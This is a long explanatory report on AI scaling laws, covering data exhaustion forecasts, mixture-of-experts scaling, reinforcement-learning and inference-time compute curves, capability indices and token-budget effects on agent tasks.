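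Poor tuning had changed the shape of the curve, as it had with Kaplan's rule, and made extra compute look harmful. Baron and colleagues still found that Lovelace and colleagues' formula generally fitted their data better than Bryant and Liu's, so it remains unsettled which of the new laws is best.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) used similar methods to estimate the best loss that a fixed dataset allows. At 200 million tokens, regularization (including weight decay) and ensembles could match the standard recipe while using 5.17 times less data. That figure compares the limits of fitted curves, which no finite training run reaches.

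### Gains from better text

Developers can also improve their training text instead of repeating it. A scaling law fitted to one data mix doesn't capture any gain from better text, and neither do most measurements of algorithmic progress, including Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimated the effect of better data by combining training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to Ultra-FineWeb, a much larger collection filtered by a trained classifier. Patel and Han trained models with different combinations, using up to 10^19 FLOP. They compared the models' average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than their loss on a fixed text, because the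 training data varied.

At 10^19 FLOP, better data gave a compute multiplier of 12.0 and better model recipes gave 3.7. The gains were mostly independent, as adding the separate effects of data and recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores. If the multipliers combine fully, the total gain is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold per year.

The split could be quite different at larger scale. Patel and Han point out that small models benefit most from careful filtering because they have little capacity, while a large model may be able to learn from messy text without much harm. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a large model might have to repeat dozens of times. This problem is worse for leading models, which Patel and Han say developers over-train by up to 100 times relative to Chinchilla's optimum.

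Many model improvements also help mainly at scales this experiment did not reach, by keeping long runs stable or making large models fit in memory. A run of 10^19 FLOP hardly needs either, and Llama 3 405B used 3.8 million times as much compute. The choice of benchmarks may also favor data, because developers often judge a data filter by whether it raises scores on tests like these. The factor of 12 is good evidence that changing the data can shift a scaling curve a long way, but not that data accounts for most of the progress in the largest models.

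### Forecasts that text would run out

In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that developers would exhaust high-quality English text by 2024 if they followed Chinchilla's rule and kept building larger models. Developers did not run out by then. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and AI2 has since trained its Olmo models on trillions of tokens per run.

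In 2024, Epoch AI revised its forecast of when developers would run out of public text. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repetition, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If trends continued, developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032, or earlier if they over-trained heavily. Llama 3's training data amounted to 5% of the central estimate.

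Over-training would use up the available text much sooner. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would be enough for a dense model with 15 trillion parameters, trained with 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. At Llama 3 8B's ratio, the same text would be enough only for a model with 160 billion parameters, trained with 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP, about a hundredth as much compute.

As of December 2026, it is too early to judge the revised forecast because its window has only just begun. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that web text grows roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially. But pretraining could keep improving after developers have used all public text, because better tuning can extract more from the same text and AI companies already make wide use of synthetic (model-generated) text. Patel and Han did not test how far synthetic text can replace new human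 writing, and they expect pretraining progress to stall if synthetic text cannot add much.

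## From dense models to mixture-of-experts: a predicted ceiling that did not hold

In a dense model, every added parameter increases the computation needed to process each token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model avoids most of that increase because it uses only some of its parameters for each token. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind fitted a scaling law to such models and predicted by extrapolation that extra experts would stop helping beyond a certain model size. Later scaling laws, which let training length and expert size vary, had no such ceiling.

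### How routing separates size from compute

A transformer alternates between attention layers and feed-forward layers. The feed-forward layers process each token separately and hold most of the parameters. An MoE model replaces some or all of them with sets of parallel feed-forward layers, called experts, and adds a router to each set. The router is usually a small layer that scores every expert for the current token. The token goes only to the experts with the highest scores, and the model adds up their outputs, weighted by score. Developers usually penalize uneven routing during training, since otherwise a few experts could receive most of the tokens and overload the chips that hold them.

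An expert uses no compute on a token that the router doesn't send to it, so the training-compute formula C ≈ 6ND becomes C ≈ 6 × active parameters × D. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, compared this estimate with a detailed count of each layer's operations and found that the two were close at every proportion of active experts.

The open model Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, according to *Kimi K3* (2026). Its routers send each token to 16 of 896 experts, or 1.8%, but 3.7% of the parameters are active because every token also passes through attention and other shared parts. Training it on a trillion tokens takes about 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Using the total parameter count instead of the active count would give 1.7 × 10^25, 27 times too high. The Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives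 2.1 trillion tokens if only active parameters count and 56 trillion if all of them do.

### DeepMind's ceiling

In *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022) trained 168 models, including dense ones for comparison. The models had between 15 million and 1.3 billion active parameters, and the routed ones had 2 to 512 experts per routed layer. They tested three kinds of router: one that learns scores and then evens out the load, one trained by reinforcement learning, and one that assigns each token to an expert by a fixed rule. They trained every model on 130 billion tokens, and each expert was the same size as the feed-forward layer it replaced.

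The fitted law was:

log L = a log N + b log Ê + c log N log Ê + d

N is the number of active parameters, and Ê is the number of experts, adjusted because the first few and the last few hundred help less than a power law predicts. The term with c lets the benefit of extra experts vary with model size, and the data clearly supported including it. With the best router, doubling the number of experts lowered the loss by about 2.4% in the smallest model but only 1.3% in the largest.

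Under this law, the effect of adding experts is proportional to b + c log N, where N is the number of active parameters. For the best router, b was -0.108 and c was 0.009, so the benefit reaches zero when N is about 10^12. The unrounded constants put this ceiling at 937 billion active parameters, about 720 times the size of the largest model in the fit. For the other two routers, the ceiling was 85 billion and 83 billion.

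Clark and colleagues strongly cautioned readers about these numbers. They expected the ceiling to rise with longer training, and they noted that an error in the second decimal place of b would move it by orders of magnitude. They also trained one routed model with 7 billion active parameters, using somewhat different settings, and it still clearly beat a dense model of that size. They favored routing and expected it to remain useful up to more than 900 billion active parameters.

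### Why the ceiling disappeared

*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski et al., 2024) varied both the length of training and the size of the experts. It defined granularity, G, as the number of smaller experts that replace one full-sized expert. At G = 8, each expert is an eighth of the usual size, and both the total number of experts and the number that process each token are eight times larger. The number of active parameters stays the same, but the router can combine experts in many more ways.

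They trained more than 100 models on 16 billion to 130 billion tokens and fitted this law:

L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

N is the total number of parameters, excluding embeddings. Raising G from 1 to 16 reduces the penalty for limited size by about 8%. Smaller experts also increase the router's work, so the best granularity depends on training compute, rising from 8 at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 64 at about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

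"Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts" found that the MoE advantage grew with scale when model size, training length and granularity were chosen together for each budget. It predicted that an MoE model trained with 10^20 FLOP would match a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute, and that this factor would exceed 40 at budgets above 10^25 FLOP.

Krajewski and colleagues attributed the 2022 ceiling mainly to the fixed training length. A model with 937 billion active parameters would be trained on only 130 billion tokens, about one for every seven parameters. Nobody would train a model that size on so little data, so the extrapolation compared two badly under-trained models.

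Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, trained over 280 dense and MoE models with up to 2.7 billion active parameters and let the exponents depend on the number of experts. Between a dense model and one with 32 experts, the exponent for active parameters fell from 0.182 to 0.156, but the exponent for data rose from 0.197 to 0.265. Extra experts therefore help less as a model grows on a fixed amount of text, as Clark and colleagues had found, but help more as the amount of text grows. The 2022 experiments could detect only the first effect because every run used 130 billion tokens.

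The formula also contributed to the predicted ceiling. Because c was positive, b + c log N had to reach zero at some model size, even though the measured benefit had only fallen by about half. A benefit that kept shrinking but never reached zero would have looked much the same between 15 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

The later laws suggest that this mattered a great deal. Under the constants that Ludziejewski and colleagues published, a 32-expert model trained on 130 billion tokens outperforms a dense one at every size. A very large dense model wins only when training lasts no more than a few billion tokens. The constants from Krajewski and colleagues also give no crossover at 130 billion tokens, so fixed training length cannot be the whole explanation. But the three studies used different data and routers, and none of them trained a model near the predicted ceiling. Better experiments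 removed the reason to expect a ceiling, but a direct test would require dense and MoE models with hundreds of billions of active parameters.

### Laws with sparsity as a variable

In their main runs, Krajewski and colleagues set the total number of experts at 64 times the number each token used. They ran a second set at 16 times and fitted it separately. Other teams have treated this ratio as a variable. Sparsity, S, is the share of experts that a token does not use, so a model that activates 2 of 100 experts for each token has a sparsity of 98%.

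At Apple, Abnar and colleagues trained models with sparsities from 0 to 98% on budgets from 3 × 10^19 to 10^21 FLOP. At every budget, sparser models had lower losses, provided that the total number of parameters could grow. The best design had more parameters in total but fewer active ones, which left compute for more training tokens. The benefit of sparsity did not noticeably weaken as the budget rose, in contrast to the 2022 result. They added two terms to the Chinchilla formula:

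L = e + a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 - S)^λ + d/((1 - S)^δ N^γ)

N is again the total parameter count. The first new term represents the effect of sparsity alone, and the second lets that effect depend on model size. The team fitted the law without any of the models at 98% sparsity, then used it to predict their losses well. This tests extrapolation from 5% of experts active to 2%, but not to larger budgets.

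*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) fitted the same formula to new runs and held out the models with the most active parameters to test extrapolation to larger models. Greater sparsity, up to 98.1%, again lowered the best achievable loss at every compute budget. As its title suggests, the design with the lowest loss per FLOP is not necessarily the best for a real cluster of chips, where memory and communication also affect running time.

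Moonshot used a sparsity law to design Kimi K2, the predecessor of K3. In the experiment, which Guo (2025) reproduces from the report, each token used eight routed experts and one shared expert while the total number of experts varied. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a commentary on the report, more experts gave a lower loss at equal compute. Moonshot chose 384 experts, compared with 256 in the similar DeepSeek-V3. K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens (*Kimi K2*, 2025), which implies about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. K2 shows that a very sparse model can train successfully at that scale, but checking the law there would also require a less sparse model trained with the same compute.

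There may still be a limit to useful sparsity. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) cites a 2022 finding by Zoph and colleagues that the gains drop sharply beyond 256 experts. K3's 896 experts do not contradict this, because K3 uses 16 at a time. Its ratio of total to active experts is 56, well below the ratio of 256 for a model with 256 experts and one active.

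The published laws differ greatly in how far their developers extended them:

| Law | Largest training run | Test outside the fitted data | Furthest extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | 10^21 FLOP | One routed model about five times larger, with different settings | 720 times, in active parameters |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 2 × 10^19 FLOP | The 20% of runs with the lowest loss | About 2.5 million times, in compute |
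| Ludziejewski and colleagues | 5 × 10^20 FLOP | The 30 runs with the lowest loss | About 2,000 times, in compute |
| Abnar and colleagues | 10^21 FLOP | Models with 98% sparsity | None beyond the tested budgets |

In the test by Ludziejewski and colleagues, the largest error in the predicted loss was 0.018, which is very good. But they chose the final constants partly by how well the resulting predictions matched those 30 runs, so the runs were not a fully independent check.

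Each of these laws also leaves something out. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) proposes a law with five variables and lists five earlier laws, none of which included more than three of those variables. A law treats the factors it omits as fixed, so it may fail when a developer changes one of them, as happened with training length and expert size.

### Equal memory and equal data

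Comparisons at equal training compute favor MoE models partly because they don't count memory. The hardware has to store every expert, including those the current token does not use. Memory traffic can also slow inference, even though the model needs few FLOP per token.

When the total number of parameters is fixed, greater sparsity leaves fewer active parameters, and loss rises once sparsity passes an optimal level. Abnar and colleagues found that this level was higher for larger models and lower for larger training budgets. At most of the budgets they tested, dense models were best up to about 500 million parameters.

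Ludziejewski and colleagues compared dense and MoE models with 1.1 billion total parameters, trained with equal compute. The models with two and four experts had lower losses than the dense model, even when all of them trained past the dense model's compute-optimal length. The MoE models could train on more text because they used 36% and 61% fewer FLOP per token. But under a fixed memory limit, the fitted law predicts that dense models become the better choice as compute budgets grow. For one 80-gigabyte chip, the predicted best choice is 16 experts at 10^22 FLOP, 8 at 10^23 and a dense model at 10^24. This ceiling on the MoE advantage disappears if the developer can use more chips.

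The extra text gives MoE models an advantage over dense ones. Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, therefore held total parameters, compute and the amount of unique text equal. They searched for a good design of each type, then trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and over 50 with about 7 billion. At equal size and compute, the MoE models beat the dense ones only when the share of active parameters was within a certain range, with the best results at about 20% for the 2-billion-parameter models. At that share, an MoE model needs roughly five times as many tokens to use the same compute. Li and colleagues got those tokens by repeating the text, and the MoE models still outperformed the dense ones.

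The best range was the same at both sizes, which conflicts with Abnar and colleagues' finding that it shifts with size. Li and colleagues suggest that the Apple models were under-trained, since some had up to 30 billion total parameters and a budget of only 10^20 FLOP. They trained their own models on at least 20 tokens per parameter. But two sizes that differ by a factor of 3.5 are weak evidence that the best range is constant. The 20% figure applies only when the total number of parameters cannot grow, so it doesn't make K3's 3.7% a mistake.

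Models with the same loss can still differ in ability. Abnar and colleagues found that sparser models did worse on reading comprehension than denser models with the same loss, but they found no such gap in language understanding or general knowledge. They suggest that reading comprehension benefits from more computation per token, and in their experiments MoE models gained more than dense ones from writing out their reasoning before answering. They also cite a 2024 study by Jelassi and colleagues, which compared models with equal total parameters and found that extra experts helped with memorization but much less with complex reasoning.

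### A lower curve or a steeper one?

Estimates of the compute multiplier for MoE range from about 2 to more than 40:

| MoE model compared with a dense one | Compute multiplier | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 8 experts, at 10^20 FLOP (Ludziejewski and colleagues) | 1.7 | Calculated from the fitted law |
| 32 experts, at 10^20 FLOP (Ludziejewski and colleagues) | 2.8 | Calculated from the fitted law |
| 32 experts, 110 million active parameters (Clark and colleagues) | 3.4 | Fitted law, equal training tokens |
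| 64-fold expansion with small experts, at 10^20 FLOP (Krajewski and colleagues) | 20 | Extrapolation |
| The same, above 10^25 FLOP (Krajewski and colleagues) | Over 40 | Extrapolation |

The highest estimates are the least reliable. Krajewski and colleagues used the same peak learning rate for every model, while Ludziejewski and colleagues adjusted it for both model size and number of experts. Poor tuning may therefore have affected dense and MoE models differently. The runs behind the 2024 law also used at least 188 tokens per active parameter, but the optimum predicted by the law is between 8 and 44. Even the comparison at 10^20 FLOP therefore relies on models with far fewer tokens per active parameter than any the team had trained.

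*Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), from the developers of the Ling models, used a scaling law to predict a multiplier of more than 7 at 10^22 FLOP for a design that activates 3.1% of its experts. To test this, they trained an MoE model with 850 million active parameters, out of 17.5 billion, and a dense model with 6.1 billion, both on a trillion tokens. The MoE model had a slightly lower loss and slightly better benchmark scores, using about a seventh of the compute. Neither model had the compute-optimal split between parameters and tokens, so the result is not directly comparable with the figures from Ludziejewski and colleagues. It is still the best evidence here that the multiplier can be well above 2 for a modern sparse design.

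The multiplier also depends on the text used for the comparison. According to Clark and colleagues' fits, the table's model with 110 million active parameters was equivalent to a dense model with 370 million parameters on their main test text, 284 million on LAMBADA, and 535 million on the Pile, a varied text collection.

The exponent changes much less than the multiplier. The constants from Ludziejewski and colleagues imply an exponent for reducible loss against compute of 0.094 for dense models and 0.098 with 32 experts. These are close because adding experts lowers the exponent for size and raises the one for data, and the two changes nearly cancel. The constants from Krajewski and colleagues give 0.063 and 0.065. With the exponents from Ludziejewski and colleagues, the multiplier grows by a factor of only 1.09 for every tenfold increase in compute, from 2.8 at 10^20 FLOP to about 4 at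 10^24. For the switch from LSTMs to transformers, the corresponding factor was 2.4. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) explains theoretically when extra experts mainly change a law's constants rather than its exponents.

Judging by these results, MoE mostly lowers the curve and changes its slope only slightly, if at all. A forecaster who knew the multiplier for a particular design could therefore shift the dense curve and keep using it over a fairly wide range. This works only while the design stays fixed, and developers keep changing it. Moonshot reports that K3 scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, a combined gain from sparser routing, new attention layers, better data and a revised training recipe.

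## Reasoning models and inference-time compute: new curves on new axes

The scaling laws in the previous sections relate performance to pretraining compute, the compute used to train a model to predict text. In 2024, developers began to spend heavily on two other inputs: reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a pretrained model by rewarding good answers, and inference-time compute, which the finished model uses each time it answers. Pretraining laws include neither input, so they did not predict how much models would improve between GPT-4o in 2024 and o3 in 2025.

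### How a model learns to reason

RL for reasoning needs problems whose answers software can check, such as mathematics questions or programming tasks with automatic tests. The model writes several attempts at each problem, usually reasoning at length before it answers, and a checker marks each attempt right or wrong. The training algorithm compares each mark with the average for that problem and makes the tokens in the better attempts more likely. If every attempt gets the same mark, there is no difference to learn from, so the model learns little from problems that are far too hard or that it has already mastered.

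Attempts that include checking steps or trying a second approach succeed more often, so training tends to lengthen the reasoning. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, so a 200-token reply takes about 4 × 10^13 FLOP and 20,000 tokens of reasoning take about 4 × 10^15.

Most of the compute in RL training also goes into generating attempts. In a typical experiment in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025), 64 of the 80 chips generated attempts and 16 updated the model. RL compute started small and grew quickly. The paper cites RL compute equal to 3.75% of pretraining compute for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model, and a more than tenfold increase in RL compute between OpenAI's o1 and o3.

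### The first curves for inference

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, which was the compute used for reinforcement learning in one chart and the compute o1 used to think before answering in the other. OpenAI put no numbers on the compute axes, so nobody outside the company could use the charts to make a forecast.

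Two other 2024 papers had already measured how much inference-time compute can improve performance. Charlie Snell and colleagues compared a small model that used extra inference-time compute with a model about 14 times larger, at equal total compute. The small model did better on problems it could already solve some of the time. On the hardest problems, pretraining a larger model was the better use of compute.

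Bradley Brown and colleagues, in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave models many attempts at each problem. An open model from DeepSeek solved 15.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, with one attempt per task and 56% with 250. The share of problems solved often followed nearly the same formula that OpenAI had used for GPT-4's programming scores, with the number of attempts in place of training compute.

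If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is:

pass@N = 1 - (1 - p)^N

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds 63% of the time, and at least one of a thousand almost always does. This helps only if something can identify a correct attempt, as software tests can for code. On problems without an automatic checker, Brown and colleagues found that methods such as choosing the most common answer stopped improving after a few hundred attempts, while the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept growing.

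Large increases in inference-time compute can bring small gains. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract visual puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute, according to the test's creator, quoted in Willison (2024). That is about five points for each tenfold increase in compute. The change of recipe between GPT-4o, which had scored 5%, and o3 mattered far more.

### Why RL curves bend

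Khatri and colleagues made the largest public attempt to find a scaling law for RL, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. They measured the average pass rate on 1,000 mathematics problems that they had held out of the training set. They then fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the pass rate against the logarithm of compute:

R(C) = R₀ + (A - R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B = 2, close to the value for the paper's best recipe, reaching 90% of the gain takes three times as much compute as reaching half, and reaching 99% takes 3.3 times as much as reaching 90%.

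A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so its curve must eventually flatten. A power law with a ceiling, A - D/C^B, would also flatten, and at high compute the two formulas are nearly identical. But at low compute the power law falls without limit, so a team has to discard its early measurements to use it. RL runs produce few measurements to begin with, and the fit for the team's longest run had about 75.

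That run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted both formulas to the first half of the run and compared the ceiling each one implied with the pass rate the model approached, about 0.65.

| Formula | Data used for the fit | Predicted ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours | 0.645 |
| Sigmoid | 5,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours | 0.645 |
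| Power law | 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours | 1.0 |
| Power law | 5,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours | 0.74 |

The sigmoid was off by about half a percentage point, less than the variation between three identical runs, whose fitted ceilings varied by up to 1.5 points either way. A second forecast, for a mixture-of-experts model, used the first 16,000 GPU-hours to predict performance up to 45,000, and the results again closely followed the curve.

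These predictions are good, but they don't extrapolate far. The first covers a doubling of compute and the second a 2.8-fold increase, while OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 covered at least a thousandfold increase. Khatri and colleagues also predicted the later part of a run from its earlier part, which is easier than predicting a new model from smaller ones. Their law applies to a fixed model and fixed training data, and they leave adding model size and pretraining compute to future work.

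### How the recipe moves the ceiling

The ceiling depends on the RL recipe. In one comparison, Khatri and colleagues raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 by using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer. This reduces a mismatch between the software that generates attempts and the software that updates the model, which compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Even a perfect fit to the earlier curve would have underestimated the new recipe's ceiling by 0.09.

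Many other choices, such as how the algorithm averages over attempts, mainly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling. The effect of a choice also depended on the rest of the recipe. In the final recipe, ScaleRL, removing the extra precision made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but still hurt the mixture-of-experts model.

As with architectures, small experiments can make the wrong recipe look better. Raising the length limit on each attempt from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but raised the performance ceiling. Larger batches had the same effect. Some recipes also became unstable before reaching a ceiling. The team's baseline did so after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when the length limit was cutting off more than 10% of its attempts.

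RL performance also depends on the pretrained model. The mixture-of-experts model passed the 8-billion-parameter model's final performance with a sixth of the RL compute, and its projected ceiling was much higher. An RL curve fitted to one pretrained model may therefore poorly predict results for another.

### Two curves that fit equally well

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested whether the sigmoid is the right curve. They compared it with a log-linear law, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points:

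R(C) = R₀ + b log(C/C_ref)

OpenAI's o1 charts show this log-linear pattern. Cheng and colleagues note that Meta reported the same pattern in April 2026 for Muse Spark, whose training scores rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of RL steps. The two laws give very different long-range forecasts because the log-linear law has no ceiling.

Cheng and colleagues trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps, one on 48,000 mathematics problems and the other on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. They fitted both laws to scores on a range of benchmarks. On average, each law explained more than 99% of the variation, and their curves were often almost indistinguishable. They then continued training to step 350, using nearly twice the compute in total.

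The copy trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear law. The copy that also trained on code began to level off, and the sigmoid did better on its average score and on several individual benchmarks. Adding 5,000 problems to the training set changed which law worked better, and a forecaster could not have known from the first 200 steps which one to choose.

The likely reason is that any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. Cheng and colleagues derived both laws from a simplified model of RL, in which training changes the probability that an AI model picks a valid strategy. Under this simplification, each law stays within 1% of the true curve as long as that probability rises by no more than about 30 percentage points.

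Extrapolations up to twice the compute were still reliable for mathematics and average scores, but less so for code and planning. Khatri and colleagues had tested their curves mainly on new problems from the training distribution, so their results provide little evidence of how well an RL law predicts abilities that the training did not target.

RL curves also depend on how many attempts the model gets. Cheng and colleagues often found that RL raised accuracy on the first attempt but lowered the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. In these cases, the model solved some problems more reliably but no longer solved others that it had occasionally solved before. A law fitted to first-attempt accuracy can therefore predict the wrong direction of change when the model gets more attempts. On BoxNet, a planning task that the original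 model rarely solved on the first attempt, RL raised both first-attempt accuracy, from 3.8% to 9.9%, and success within 1,024 attempts, from 34% to 51%.

### Equal loss, different ability

RL weakened the link between pretraining loss and what a finished model can do. Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 scaling-law study, published evidence of this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), which points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the RL stage.

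The evidence compares loss with a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Anthropic uses its own version. The table shows Kaplan's figures, as reported by Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, next to Epoch AI's scores.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
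|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 | 128–130 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly equal across the three Claude models | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly equal across the three Claude models | 133 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly equal across the three Claude models | 140 | 141.6 |

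The losses for OpenAI's models were measured on OpenAI's own test text, so they cannot be compared with the losses for the Claude models. Claude 3.6 Sonnet is the common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Epoch AI's scores put the three models in the same order, and its uncertainty ranges for o3 and GPT-4.5 do not overlap. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 and Anthropic's index rose by 10 points. At that rate, matching o3 without reasoning training would have required a loss about 0.034 below GPT-4.5's.

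In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) credits RL with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of RL from that of inference-time compute. Epoch AI takes each model's best benchmark scores across different amounts of thinking, and it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning. Part of the gap between models with equal loss therefore comes from longer thinking.

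None of this contradicts the law for pretraining loss. Kaplan still recommends using loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and describes it as a lower bound on capability rather than an upper one. Jakub Pachocki, the OpenAI chief scientist who published the company's losses, also listed advances outside pretraining among the things loss misses (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*).

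Total training compute has become a less reliable guide as well. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had focused on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 still scored about 13 points higher on the index, which is a problem for regulations that use training compute to decide which models they cover.

### What reasoning training was worth

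Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimated that GPT-4o would have needed roughly 10 times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on two sets of mathematics problems. About half of the gain came from RL, which improves answers even with extended thinking turned off, and the rest came from the thinking.

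A multiplier of 10 is larger than most gains from the mixture-of-experts designs in the previous section, and OpenAI obtained it within a few months. But all three tests have clear right answers in fields that developers target with RL. The multiplier could be much smaller for tasks such as writing, which have no reliable automatic checker. The estimate also assumes that benchmark scores would have kept rising with pretraining compute as they had before.

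Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had before. It also found that time horizons measured by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, began growing 40% faster in October 2024. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the leading score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

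The timing matches only roughly, because OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, five months after the estimated break in the index. Estimates of such breaks are imprecise when only a few models set each new record, and other things improved in the same period. The pairs of models with equal loss are stronger evidence that reasoning training contributed a lot, because they rule out better pretraining as the main explanation.

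Anyone who had extrapolated the index from 2022 and 2023 would have predicted too little progress. A developer's scaling law for pretraining loss would not have prevented that mistake, even if it was accurate throughout.

### Token budgets and long tasks

A single score no longer describes what a reasoning model can do, because the result depends on how long the evaluator lets the model work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measured this in *More compute, more capability* (2026). It gave AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, very different token budgets.

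On the cybersecurity tasks tested, success rates rose steadily with the token budget, and agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two software benchmarks by about 25%.

AISI then compared the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve a task with the time the task takes a skilled person. Across 78 of its own tasks and 211 of METR's, this minimum grew as a power law in human time, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens.

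AISI also estimates that a one-minute task takes roughly thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. These figures rise much faster than the fitted law, under which an hour-long task should need at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute one. The fitted exponent is more reliable because it comes from the data, though individual tasks vary widely around the fit, and the fit includes only tasks that some agent solved.

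A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which can make a model look as if it has reached its limit. No model completed one simulated cyberattack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. AISI also estimated the length of cybersecurity task that the best models complete 80% of the time. This rose from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million, a sevenfold increase for twenty times the tokens.

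The token budget affects the trend as well as the level, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, the growth trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Two forecasters could therefore extrapolate from the same models and reach quite different dates if they used different budgets.

More compute does not help on every task. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. The need to check answers also limited repeated sampling in 2024. AISI is still looking for ways to predict high-budget results from runs with smaller budgets, so there is not yet a tested equivalent for agents of the small training runs used to fit a pretraining law.

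### Does RL scale poorly?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in 2025 that the rapid gains from RL could not last. His *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* used OpenAI's published benchmark results to compare RL compute with inference-time compute. Matching the gain from 100 times more inference-time compute typically took 10,000 times more RL compute, so RL's slope on a logarithmic chart is half as steep.

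Such increases are practical only when RL uses little compute to begin with. If RL starts at 3.75% of pretraining compute, as it did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a tenfold increase brings it to 37.5% and raises total training compute by only about a third. A 10,000-fold increase would bring RL to 375 times pretraining compute.

Ord's explanation is that RL mostly teaches models to use longer reasoning productively and improves them less at any fixed length. If so, future gains would have to come mainly from more reasoning tokens, which add to the cost of every answer. In the online version of the essay, *How well does RL scale*, Ord concludes that scaling compute will bring less progress than people expect and that this lengthens timelines to advanced AI.

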